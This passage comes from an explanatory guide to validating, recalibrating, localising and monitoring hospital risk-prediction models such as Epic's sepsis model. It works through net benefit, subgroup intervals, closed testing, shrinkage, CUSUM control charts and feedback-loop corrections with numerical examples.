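TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts and n the number of patients. At t = 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false alerts cancel one true alert. At a hospital where 10% of patients have the outcome, the model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% gives 60 true and 90 false alerts per 1,000 patients. Its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.090/9 = 0.050. At a hospital where 2% have the outcome, it gives 12 true and 98 false alerts per 1,000 patients, and its net benefit is 0.012 − 0.098/9, or about 0.001.

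| | Outcome frequency 10% | Outcome frequency 2% |
|---|---|---|
| **t = 5%** (19 false alerts cancel one true alert) | | |
| Alerts from the model | 0.055 | 0.007 |
| Alert on everyone | 0.053 | −0.032 |
| **t = 10%** (9 false alerts cancel one true alert) | | |
| Alerts from the model | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Alert on everyone | 0 | −0.089 |
| **t = 20%** (4 false alerts cancel one true alert) | | |
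| Alerts from the model | 0.038 | −0.013 |
| Alert on everyone | −0.125 | −0.225 |

Alerting on no one always has a net benefit of 0. A net benefit of 0.050 is as good as finding 50 true cases per 1,000 patients with no false alerts. At the second hospital, the model finds 12 of the 20 patients with the outcome. However, at t = 10% the false alerts cancel nearly all of that gain, and at t = 20% the hospital would do better without the model. At the first hospital, if staff would accept 19 false alerts for each true one, assessing every patient is almost as good as using the model.

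The formula implies that a model beats alerting on no one only if its PPV is higher than t. At t = 10%, the model is therefore clearly worthwhile at the first hospital, where its PPV is 40%, and barely worthwhile at the second, where its PPV is about 11%.

A decision curve plots net benefit against t for the model, for alerting on everyone and for alerting on no one. The table changed only t and kept the alerts the same, but in a decision curve the alert threshold changes with t. Riley and colleagues show that their heart attack model had a higher net benefit than both alternatives at every threshold up to 44%. Their model of breast cancer recurrence was no better than treating everyone at thresholds below 38%, so doctors who would treat at a 20% risk would gain nothing from it. At Mass General Brigham, the model had a net benefit only at low thresholds.

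Net benefit depends on what the hospital counts as a true alert. Suppose half of the 60 true alerts at the first hospital came after doctors had begun treatment. Staff would still have to respond to these alerts, but the patients would gain nothing. If the hospital counts them as false, there are 30 true and 120 false alerts, and net benefit falls from 0.050 to 0.017.

The threshold that suits the response team's workload may differ from the one clinicians would choose. If clinicians want to assess every patient with a risk above 10% but the team can see only half of them, a higher threshold will fit the team's capacity but miss patients the clinicians consider worth assessing. The hospital then has a reason to enlarge the team or make each assessment quicker. Spare time alone is no reason to lower the threshold below 10%, because the additional alerts would do more harm than good by the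 clinicians' own standard.

### Step 8: Check subgroups, including small ones

A model can work well on average and badly for one group of patients, so the hospital should also check its performance by group. It should choose the groups in advance, beginning with those who already receive late diagnoses or worse care, and report the number of cases (patients with the outcome) next to every result, because results based on few cases are imprecise. With 100 cases in a group, the 95% interval for an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 1 runs from about 0.82 to 1.22. With ten cases it runs from about 0.54 to 1.86, so even a model that predicted a third too few cases for the group could appear correct.

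Intervals computed by software can be misleading when there are very few cases. Mass General Brigham's results include 1,397 obstetric admissions, with one case of sepsis under Sepsis-3 and one under the Adult Sepsis Event definition. The AUROC was 0.80 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.81) under Sepsis-3 and 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) under the Adult Sepsis Event definition. These intervals are narrow because they reflect only how much scores vary among patients without sepsis, not how the model would score the next obstetric patient with sepsis.

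The Toronto study has the same problem. Kwong and colleagues concluded that their final model was safe for every subgroup because its sensitivity was above 90% in all of them. For girls, the sensitivity was 100%, with a reported interval of 100% to 100%, but only six of the girls' kidneys were obstructed. The exact interval for six out of six is 54% to 100%. Among children with swelling on both sides, only one kidney was obstructed, which is too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity.

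When a group is this small, the hospital can combine data from several years or several sites. Clinicians can also read the chart of every case the model missed, which may reveal a cause that no statistic would show, such as a missing input. A separate threshold set for a group with ten cases would mostly reflect chance.

Differences in AUROC between groups also need careful interpretation. Among the most urgent emergency patients at Mass General Brigham, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.74, against 0.89 overall, but their narrower case mix could explain much of the gap. Sensitivity at the chosen threshold and the O:E ratio are better guides to whether a group will be treated fairly, but both depend on the recorded outcome. If doctors order fewer blood cultures for one group, Sepsis-3 will identify fewer of its cases, and the missed patients will count as correct predictions of no sepsis.

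### Step 9: Report the results

TRIPOD+AI (2024), which Mass General Brigham followed, is a checklist of what a report on a prediction model should contain. For a local validation, the most important items are the patients, the outcome definition, the handling of missing data, the reasoning behind the sample size, and calibration and discrimination with confidence intervals. PROBAST+AI, the 2025 update of PROBAST, helps readers judge whether a study's design makes its results unreliable, and covers machine learning as well as regression. A hospital can use TRIPOD+AI to write up its own test and PROBAST+AI to judge a vendor's evidence. A well-designed, fully reported study can still find that a model performs poorly.

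### What a local validation cannot show

A local validation shows whether predictions are accurate and how many alerts staff should expect, but not whether patients do better when staff receive the alerts. Doctors may already have recognised the patients the model flags, nurses may begin to ignore frequent alerts, or the treatment may not help. Net benefit does not measure this either, because it assumes that each true alert brings the benefit clinicians had in mind when they chose t.

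Comparing deaths before and after a hospital switches on a model is unreliable. The 2023 comparison found lower mortality after a hospital introduced Epic's sepsis alerts, but Dutta and colleagues point out that greater awareness of sepsis could have led staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose that 24 of 100 patients with sepsis die. If the alerts lead staff to diagnose 50 more patients with mild sepsis, all of whom would have survived anyway, mortality falls from 24% to 16% (24 of 150) even though the alerts saved nobody.

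An impact trial randomly assigns some patients, wards or hospitals to receive the alerts and others to usual care, then compares their outcomes. Randomising whole wards is often better for alerts, because a nurse who learns to spot sepsis from them will treat all her patients differently, including those assigned to usual care. The trial can count deaths among all patients in each group, whether or not they were diagnosed with sepsis, so additional diagnoses cannot create an apparent benefit. It can also measure harms such as unnecessary antibiotics.

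Before such a trial, a small study should show clinicians the predictions and record how they use them, including how often they override an alert or follow a wrong one. The reporting guidelines are DECIDE-AI for these early studies, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for trial results.

Impact trials need many more patients than a local validation. If 15% of patients with sepsis die and alerts could reduce this to 13%, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 4,700 patients with sepsis in each group, and more if it randomised wards. If 3% of admissions have sepsis, the trial would have to cover over 300,000 admissions, so few hospitals could run one alone.

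*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, reviewed 86 trials, of which 70 (81%) reported positive results on their main measure. Most tested deep learning on medical images, especially in gastroenterology and radiology, where a doctor can check the finding on the spot. These trials are weak evidence that a sepsis alert will help, because the alert's benefit depends on how quickly a busy ward responds.

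## How can a model be adjusted to a new hospital?

If local validation finds errors, a hospital can correct some of them by moving the alert threshold, but others require changing the model. Small changes need few local patients but correct few kinds of error. Retraining can correct far more, but it needs thousands of patients and can introduce new errors. Before making any of these changes, researchers should measure how the model performs on the new patients, a rule restated in *TRIPOD-Cluster*, the reporting guidance by Debray and colleagues. Some faults can be fixed without updating the model. When the Toronto kidney model failed because of a file format, converting the files restored most of its accuracy.

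*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of 70 guidance papers, found that most recommend recalibration, revision (re-estimating individual predictor weights) or extension (adding predictors).

| Change | What the analyst estimates | Local patients with the outcome needed, roughly | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New alert threshold | One cut-off | 100 | None |
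| New intercept | One number | 75 to 100 | None |
| Logistic recalibration | Intercept and slope | 200 | None, if the slope is positive |
| Revision | Weights of some or all predictors | At least 10 per weight | Changes it |
| Full retraining | The whole model | 1,000 or more for a complex model | Changes it |

The figures are orders of magnitude, and the ten patients per weight come from an old rule of thumb that is often too low.

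### Moving the threshold

A hospital can choose a threshold using only stored scores and outcomes. With 100 cases, a threshold that appears to catch 60% of them could truly catch from 50% to 70%, which is precise enough for a first setting.

The same cut-off can have very different sensitivity and specificity in different groups of patients. Patel and colleagues compare two tests of Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, which estimates the risk of death within a year, at a cut-off of 45. Sensitivity was 63% and specificity 70% among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, compared with 23% and 98% among people aged 65 or over in the south-eastern United States.

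A hospital can also set different thresholds for different groups. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 9 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity for all encounters, but Dutta and colleagues found that the best threshold for patients admitted through the emergency department was 18. At 18, the PPV in that group was 19.5% and sensitivity was 69%. The software could apply this threshold only after a doctor had decided to admit the patient, but many cases of sepsis begin before then.

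### A worked recalibration

A new threshold leaves the displayed risks as they were. If doctors read those risks, or if the hospital wants a threshold based on the consequences of treatment, it has to correct the numbers themselves. Logistic recalibration does this with the formula

log-odds of p′ = a + b × (log-odds of p)

where p is the original predicted risk and p′ the corrected one. Fixing b at 1 gives the simplest version, a new intercept, which raises or lowers every patient's log-odds by the same amount.

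Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into three groups, and the local records show that it overestimates risk.

| | Low | Middle | High | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 600 | 280 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the outcome | 60 | 40 | 30 | 130 |
| Observed frequency | 10% | 14% | 25% | 13% |
| Original predicted risk | 10% | 20% | 50% | 17.6% |
| After a new intercept (a = −0.40, b = 1) | 7% | 14% | 40% | 13% |
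| After logistic recalibration (a = −1.10, b = 0.5) | 10% | 14% | 25% | 13% |

The new intercept makes the total right, but the predictions remain too extreme. Adding a slope of 0.5, which halves the original log-odds, corrects this. For the high group, the original risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, so the corrected log-odds are −1.10, a risk of 25%. For the middle group, the original risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Half of that is −0.69, and subtracting 1.10 gives −1.79, a risk of 14%.

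All three versions rank the high group above the middle group and the middle group above the low group, so the AUROC is 0.60 for each. But recalibration changes which patients are treated. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is 20% or more, the original model selects 400 patients, of whom 70 have the outcome, and its net benefit is −0.0125. After recalibration, the model selects only the 120 patients in the high group, of whom 30 have the outcome, and its net benefit is 0.0075.

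At this threshold, updating only the intercept would have led to the same decisions. At a threshold of 30%, it would have led to different decisions for the high-risk group, because their predicted risk would still be 40% when only 25% have the outcome.

Recalibrating the whole hospital together keeps patients in the same order, so the hospital could flag the same 120 patients by raising the threshold on the old scale from 20% to 50%. Recalibration therefore adds nothing to an alert whose threshold the hospital has already chosen from local data, unless someone reads the predicted risk. Recalibrating each ward separately can change the order of patients from different wards, and therefore the hospital-wide AUROC.

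### Deciding how far to go

Recalibration is not enough when predictors relate differently to the outcome at the new hospital. But in a small sample, these relations can look different by chance. Closed testing is a procedure for deciding how much the local data justify changing the model. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* applied it to two models of early death after heart valve replacement, with four options: no update, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, or new weights for all predictors.

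The analyst fits all four versions and first tests whether the one with new weights fits the local patients significantly better than the original. If not, the hospital keeps the original. Otherwise, the analyst compares the version with new weights against the one with only a new intercept, then against the one with a new intercept and slope, and stops at the simplest version that fits about as well. Testing in this order keeps the overall chance of an unnecessary update near the chosen level, usually 5%. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends the procedure to models that predict more than two possible outcomes.

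Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much more probable the observed outcomes are under one version of the model than under another. In the example above, comparing the original model with the one that has a new intercept and slope gives a statistic of 37.6, and a value above 6.0 is significant for two new parameters. With only 100 patients in the same proportions, 13 of them with the outcome, the statistic would be 3.8. The procedure would then leave the model unchanged, even though it predicts about a third too many cases. A "no update" result from a small hospital may therefore mean only that the hospital has too little data.

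*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* compared closed testing with strategies that always recalibrated or always refitted a model at regular intervals. Refitting re-estimated 15 parameters each time, while recalibration re-estimated one or two. Closed testing led to fewer updates at every interval. Fewer updates help a hospital that must check and approve each new version, but do not by themselves show that the predictions were better.

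Closed testing makes a hospital choose between the old weights and the new ones. Shrinkage combines them. Suppose the original model, built on a very large foreign sample, gives a predictor a weight of 0.40, and a small local sample suggests 1.00 with a standard error (SE) of 0.50. The local estimate is unbiased but very imprecise, while the foreign one is precise but may be wrong for this hospital. If the true weight typically differs between hospitals by T, the best compromise is

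new weight = old weight + w × (local estimate − old weight), where w = T² / (T² + SE²)

With T = 0.30, w is about 0.26 and the new weight is 0.56, much closer to the old value. With nine times as many local patients, the SE would fall to 0.17 and w would rise to about 0.76, so the new weight would depend mostly on the local data. An analyst can estimate T well only from many hospitals. In practice, analysts usually choose the amount of shrinkage by testing several values on local patients held back from the fitting.

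Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that a hospital without enough data for any of this choose the published model whose original patients had an average outcome closest to the local average. Across six surgical centres, models from more similar centres were better calibrated (rank correlations of 0.80 for patients treated with surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy). However, all the patients had the same disease. A new intercept would also probably correct much of the same error using the same local information.

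### Transferred, tuned and local models compared

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) tested three ways of getting a sepsis model for an intensive care unit at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, in *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models*. They had data on 6,891 patients from the Boston database MIMIC-III, 1,057 with sepsis, but only 453 past patients from Ruijin, 144 with sepsis. They built a boosted-tree model and a neural network.

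Fine-tuning started with a six-layer network trained on Boston patients. The first three layers were then kept fixed while the last three were trained on Ruijin patients, and finally all six were adjusted. This works like shrinkage, because training starts from the Boston weights and changes them only as much as the local data support.

| Training data | Boosted trees, AUROC at Ruijin | Neural network, AUROC at Ruijin |
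|---|---|---|
| Boston only | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Ruijin only | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Boston, then Ruijin | 0.93 | 0.93 |

These figures are for predictions four hours before sepsis. Using local data raised the AUROC by 0.06, and starting from the Boston model added only 0.01. The training and test sets both came from the same 453 patients, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues also trained on smaller samples of the Ruijin patients, to imitate a hospital with fewer records, and reported that starting from the Boston model helped at every sample size.

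At the default threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned neural network also classified fewer cases correctly than the one trained only on local data (78% against 84%). It ranked cases by risk at least as well, so it probably needed a new threshold as well.

All the AUROCs are probably too high, because antibiotics help to define sepsis and were among the models' most important predictors. The comparison patients were also unusually easy to tell apart from those with sepsis, since none had sepsis at any time in intensive care. The final system, an average of the two tuned models, had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 on 67 new patients, compared with 0.94 on past records.

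When both hospitals have plenty of patients, a model from the other hospital may add nothing. The septic shock network that Tan and colleagues studied performed best in both cities when trained only on local patients. By contrast, the Framingham model of high blood pressure came close to the best new local model in Norway after only a simple recalibration.

The choice of adjustment therefore depends first on whether the model still ranks patients well by risk. If it doesn't, the choice depends on whether the hospital has enough cases to estimate new weights from its own data alone.

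### Localising the Epic Sepsis Model

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model had fixed weights, so a hospital could adjust little besides the threshold. For version 2, Epic fixes the type of model (boosted trees), the inputs and the settings that control training. The model uses 66 features that Epic selected from 900 candidate variables using data from three health systems. A hospital can run the global version as supplied, or localise it by matching each input to its own records and training the model on its own past patients.

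Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for localising its sepsis model, according to Patel and colleagues. If 3% involve sepsis, that is about 1,050 cases, or 16 per feature. A large health system sees that many encounters in a few months, but a small hospital may need years, and by then its oldest records may no longer represent its current patients. Mass General Brigham pooled about 250,000 encounters from its nine hospitals over five months of 2023. This gave even its two smallest hospitals a localised model, though one trained mostly on patients from elsewhere in the system.

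Published accounts differ on what the training does. Wong and colleagues describe fine-tuning, which updates the model's existing parameters, while *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes reweighting its predictors. Dutta and colleagues refer only to local training. The difference matters for a hospital with few cases, because a fine-tuned model keeps some of what it learned from the original three systems, whereas a model trained from scratch keeps only their choice of features.

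After Patel and colleagues published their review, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the studies in it had mostly tested first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model includes localisation to address variation between sites. The evidence that localisation does this is indirect.

Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.89 with their localised copy, while Epic had reported 0.84 to 0.88 at the three systems that supplied the original data. They suggest that local training may explain why the model did not perform worse outside those systems. But the global version also performed well at Tufts, where its AUROC was 0.86 per hospitalisation, within Epic's range and above the localised copies at Michigan (0.82) and Oregon (0.85). At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, it had 62% sensitivity and 88% specificity. The localised copy at Oregon had the same specificity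 at 60% sensitivity, and Michigan's specificity was lower, at 83%.

These studies differed in patients and methods, so their figures cannot show that localisation is useless either. Lack of local training is only one of several possible reasons for Tufts's much lower AUROC per prediction. The Tufts researchers expect that adjusting the model to their own data would improve it.

Currey and Tarabichi (2025), cited by Dutta and colleagues, compared the two versions on emergency patients at one safety-net hospital and found AUROCs of 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for version 1. The versions also differ in model type, inputs and the definition of sepsis used in training, so the gain of 0.13 does not measure the effect of localisation. The four-system study cannot measure it either, because every site had fine-tuned the model first.

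Large differences between hospitals remained after localisation in the four systems, both in the AUROC and in the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases. Local training also does not guarantee accurate risk estimates. At Mass General Brigham, predicted and observed risk differed by an average of about 5 percentage points under the Sepsis-3 definition, although only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. Part of that gap arises because the test used each patient's highest score, but a hospital would still have to recalibrate the localised score before showing doctors a probability.

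A hospital that already plans a silent trial could test directly, with little extra work, whether localisation helps. It could run the global and localised copies on the same patients, as the four systems did with versions 1 and 2, and compare how many patients each copy flags at the same sensitivity. If the localised copy flags no fewer, the hospital can keep the global one and set its own threshold.

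### Many versions, and errors learned as truth

If each of the 95 organisations that use version 2 retrains it on local data, they will be using 95 different models with the same name. A published test of one copy is then weaker evidence about the others, and a fault found at one hospital may not exist at another. Each retrained copy needs its own validation on patients who were not in its training data. Regulators also have to decide which planned updates a developer may make without a new review.

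A less visible problem with local training is that it uses the hospital's records as the correct answers, so the model is trained to classify patients with untreated sepsis as not having it.

Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 elderly patients with vague symptoms have sepsis, but doctors at one hospital recognise only 20 of them. A model developed at a hospital that recognises nearly all such cases predicts a risk of 4%. The rate in the local records is 2%, so the model appears in local validation to overestimate risk twofold, and recalibrating or retraining it on those records lowers its prediction to 2%. The updated model matches the records but predicts only half the true risk. Its alerts will tend to miss the patients whom doctors at that hospital already miss.

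Tests on the same records cannot detect this error, because it affects the test outcomes as well as the training data. Alerts can add to it. All four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues used version 1 alerts before switching to version 2, so their version 2 training records may include cases that those alerts helped to identify or prevent.

A hospital that keeps the global copy can look for such errors. Clinicians can read the charts of patients flagged only by the global copy, particularly those who never had a blood culture. If many of them had an infection that staff recognised late or missed, the error is in the hospital's records, and the global copy's higher risk estimates were closer to the truth.

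## How can a deployed model be monitored?

Hospitals monitor a deployed model by checking whether it behaves as expected, often enough to catch a fault before it affects many patients. Only patients' outcomes can show whether the predictions are still right, and these arrive late, so hospitals also watch for earlier but less conclusive signs of a fault.

| What the hospital watches | Earliest warning | What it can reveal |
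|---|---|---|
| Number of scores and missing inputs | Same day | A broken data feed |
| Values of each input | Days | A new laboratory code, new equipment, different patients |
| Predicted risks and number of alerts | Days to weeks | A change large enough to affect staff workload |
| An early substitute for the outcome | Days to weeks | A likely loss of accuracy |
| The outcome itself | The prediction period plus the time needed to confirm cases | Loss of calibration, discrimination or PPV |

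### Early signs and their limits

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes how Mayo Clinic in Minnesota monitors Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The model has 126 inputs and makes about 80,000 predictions a day. A monitoring screen shows the number of predictions, the share of missing values, and how the last two weeks of each input compare with the training data. It also ranks the inputs by their importance to the model, so a reviewer can look first at the shifts most likely to matter. A reviewer checks the screen every Monday and Thursday, which takes 5 to 10 minutes.

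These checks revealed that the model was gradually receiving fewer results for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for the test, which the model did not recognise. The patients had not changed. The team found the fault and fixed it by linking the new code to the old input, without needing any outcome data.

Most of the 14 errors that Faust lists from 2019 to 2023 were computing faults, such as late database updates, an unannounced server reboot and failures after an upgrade of the record system. The list is a convenience sample, but it agrees with Kopanitsa's finding that missing and late inputs were the main cause of worsening calibration in four other models. Some of these faults are predictable. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, advise monitoring teams to follow hospital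 announcements so they know about a new guideline or laboratory code before it affects the model.

A shift in inputs does not always make predictions worse. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* tested a Scottish model, trained on data up to May 2014, on patients from 2015 to 2017. The predicted risks rose as the population aged, but the AUROC did not fall significantly. The model already assigned higher risks to older people, so it handled the change correctly. Predictions can also get worse while the inputs look the same, for example when better treatment makes the predicted risks too high.

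Statistical tests can also flag harmless shifts. Mayo's screen marks an input in red when a test gives a P value below 0.05, so about six of the 126 inputs would turn red by chance even if nothing had changed. Two weeks of data contain over a million predictions, so the test comparing them with the training data can detect differences far too small to matter. The size of a shift and the importance of the input are better guides to whether a shift matters than the P value. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for a stated limit on false alarms and separate tests for changes in the data and losses in performance.

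Some outcomes happen too late to be useful for monitoring. A model of ten-year cardiovascular risk would need ten years of follow-up. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest watching an earlier event, for example by measuring a 30-day survival model's AUROC for predicting survival to five days. A fall in this AUROC is a reason to investigate, though it does not prove that the 30-day predictions are worse.

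### A control chart, step by step

A control chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a set limit. The simplest kind places limits three standard deviations above and below the average, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* does to find unusual X-rays and scans. Suppose a model normally averages 40 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. The limits are then about 21 and 59. Because the chart tests each day separately, a lasting rise to an average of 48 will trigger an alarm on only about one day in 20.

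A cumulative chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from successive patients. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of deterioration for each patient. An observed-minus-expected chart adds 1 for each patient who deteriorates and subtracts the predicted risk, 0.2, for every patient. If the model is right, the line stays fairly close to zero. If the line reaches 12, 12 more patients have deteriorated than the model predicted.

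This chart is easy to read, but a period with few deteriorations can hide a later excess. If only 10 of the first 100 patients deteriorate, the line falls to −10, and an excess of 10 cases would only bring it back to zero. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart avoids this by never falling below zero. A simple version also subtracts 0.25 for each patient, slightly more than the expected risk, so that the line tends to fall when the model is right. Each deterioration then raises the line by 0.75, and each patient who stays well lowers it by 0.25.

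| Patient | Deteriorates? | Observed minus expected | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3 | No | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | No | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.80 | 1.75 |

The hospital chooses the limit at which the CUSUM raises an alarm. A lower limit catches a real change sooner but gives more false alarms. The table shows the average wait before an alarm if the true risk stays at 20%, and if it rises to 33%, which doubles the odds.

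| Alarm limit | Patients until a false alarm (risk still 20%) | Patients until a true alarm (risk now 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 125 | about 26 |
| 4 | about 275 | about 38 |
| 5 | about 555 | about 49 |
| 6 | about 1,060 | about 61 |

If the hospital has five such patients a day, a limit of 3 gives a false alarm about every 25 days and detects the change in about 5 days. A limit of 6 gives a false alarm about every seven months and detects the change in about 12 days. The higher limit is better for most hospitals, since an extra week's delay is less of a burden than investigating a false alarm every month. Smaller changes take much longer to find. If the risk rises only to 25%, the chart no longer tends to rise or fall, and it reaches the limit only by chance.

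Patients have different predicted risks. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes a CUSUM chart that allows for this and applies it to complications among the patients of 45 surgeons in Lyon. To detect a doubling of the odds, the chart adds ln(2 / (1 + p)) when a patient with predicted risk p has the outcome, and subtracts ln(1 + p) when the patient does not. An outcome therefore adds more when the predicted risk was low (0.64 at a 5% risk, 0.29 at a 50% risk). A second chart is used to detect a fall in the odds, which for a prediction model would mean that the predicted risks have become too high.

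The hospital also has to decide how large a change the chart should detect. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) describes a chart designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low Apgar score, a sign that a newborn is in poor condition.

### What monitoring has detected

Feng, Phillips and colleagues simulated a model that forecasts blood pressure. At the 30th patient, they changed the average starting blood pressure slightly and its relation to later blood pressure substantially. The alarm came at the 35th patient. This is close to a best case, because it is a single run with a large, sudden change. They also ran three charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 14%.

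Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, tested a CUSUM chart on real records, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the covid-19 pandemic when they left the model unchanged, but the model stayed well calibrated when they retrained it continually.

Their simulations show that retraining can also delay an alarm. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 patients later if the model was learning from new data, because each update corrected part of the error. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, often because retraining had already corrected the model. If a hospital retrains its model, the absence of an alarm therefore does not show that nothing has changed. False alarms were also more common than intended in some tests, with a rate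 of 19% to 24% for continually retrained decision trees against a target of 10%.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran risk-adjusted CUSUM charts on the outputs of two commercial chest X-ray tools, using past images from two National Health Service trusts in Britain. For each type of finding, they simulated 5,000 series to set a limit with about a 5% chance of a false alarm. The charts signalled few changes, but they tracked how often each tool reported a finding, not whether it was correct. They would not have detected a tool missing more real cases if its false positives rose by the same number. The chart results cover only one trust, because the platform deleted the other's raw data after 30 days. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

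The same study asked radiology staff to accept or reject each tool's output in ten sessions over three months. Agreement was stable at one trust and rose over time at the other. The researchers suggest that staff there may have begun to rely on the tools too readily. If so, a hospital that measured accuracy by staff agreement would have recorded an improvement even though the tools had not changed.

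A routine check can also find drift, but perhaps after a long delay. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model to prompt doctors to discuss end-of-life preferences with cancer patients. According to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, a routine check found that the model had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting death during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led a study of the model, said the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a discussion with patients who needed one.

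### Monitoring when clinicians act on predictions

These charts assume that the recorded outcomes show what would have happened without the model. Once staff act on alerts, successful treatment can hide a real rise in risk.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians could book a follow-up appointment or discharge the patient without one, and the true risks rose at the 500th patient. A monitoring chart that ignored the effect of the appointments was the fastest to detect the change in some scenarios and among the slowest in others. Where it was fastest, this was partly because the positive predictive value (PPV) fell when clinicians began to use the model, before any true risk changed.

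One solution is to withhold the predictions for a random share of patients and measure the model's performance on them. This gives an unbiased estimate, and comparing the two groups' outcomes shows whether the alerts help. But this method is slow. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, 3% of them with sepsis, has 600 sepsis cases. If it withholds alerts for a tenth of patients, it gets 60 cases a year in that group and needs 15 months to reach the 75 required for a rough estimate of calibration.

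Ansari and colleagues also object that withholding alerts becomes harder to justify once a model is part of normal care, because patients without them may be worse off. This objection is strongest when a trial has shown that the alerts help. Many alerts lack such evidence, and withholding some of them for a limited period would help show whether they benefit patients.

Tracking patients' outcomes, such as deaths from sepsis, avoids this problem but does not measure the model's accuracy, because deaths can rise, fall or stay level for unrelated reasons.

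Another solution is to chart only patients who received no extra treatment, since the model did not alter their outcomes. The study of nausea after surgery did this. The method works if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome, or if the difference between treated and untreated patients stays constant. The method weakens as clinicians rely more on the model. If they treat nearly everyone with a high predicted risk, few high-risk patients remain on the chart, and a change that mainly affects those patients takes much longer to detect.

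Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the measured figures instead. Let D be the outcome and A an alert, and let CE be the causal effect of the model, meaning the outcome rate with the model minus the rate without it. CE is negative if the model prevents harm. If the model affects care only through alerts, patients without an alert fare the same either way, so the whole difference falls on the flagged patients:

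PPV = P(D given alert) − CE / P(alert)

In the earlier example, a model flagged 100 of 1,000 patients, and treatment reduced the number who deteriorated among them from 40 to 20. The measured PPV was 20%. Across the hospital, the outcome rate fell from 6% to 4%, so CE is −0.02. The corrected PPV is 0.20 − (−0.02 / 0.10) = 0.40, the true value. Sensitivity has a similar correction:

sensitivity = 1 − P(D and no alert) / (P(D) − CE)

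This gives 1 − 0.02 / 0.06 = 67%, also the true value, compared with a measured 50%.

In practice, the hospital does not know what the outcome rate would have been without the model. It could use the rate from before the model went live, but other changes in care would distort the result. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate CE from the effect of the treatment:

CE = (effect of treatment × share treated) after the model went live − (effect of treatment × share treated) before

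In the example, no patients received the extra treatment before, and 10% received it afterwards. The treatment lowered their risk by 20 percentage points on average, so CE = −0.20 × 0.10 − 0 = −0.02.

The correction assumes that the outcome is binary, that the model makes one prediction per patient or visit and affects care only through its alerts, and that the hospital knows how well the treatment works. An error in the estimated treatment effect makes the corrected PPV wrong too. If the hospital believed that the treatment lowered risk by 10 percentage points instead of 20, the corrected PPV would be 30%, not 40%.

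That error largely cancels out if the model changes who is treated but not how many, as when a hospital has a fixed number of intensive care beds. Otherwise the hospital needs a good estimate of the treatment effect, ideally from a trial.

In simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones, although the PPV became unstable at high thresholds, where there were few alerts. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on hospital data. It also does not fit sepsis alerts well, because the Epic model rescores each patient every 15 or 20 minutes and staff may see a rising score before any alert. A hospital with such a model can still track how often unflagged patients have the outcome.

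### Deciding in advance who acts, and when

Someone has to act on an alarm, and the action is easier to agree on before there is a problem. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitoring plans at Stanford Health Care. Each plan covers whether the software is running properly, whether its output is still accurate, and whether the system still benefits patients and clinicians. It names the measures, the review dates, the person responsible and the action to take, which can include retiring the system. Keyes and colleagues also say that monitoring is costly for health systems with limited resources.

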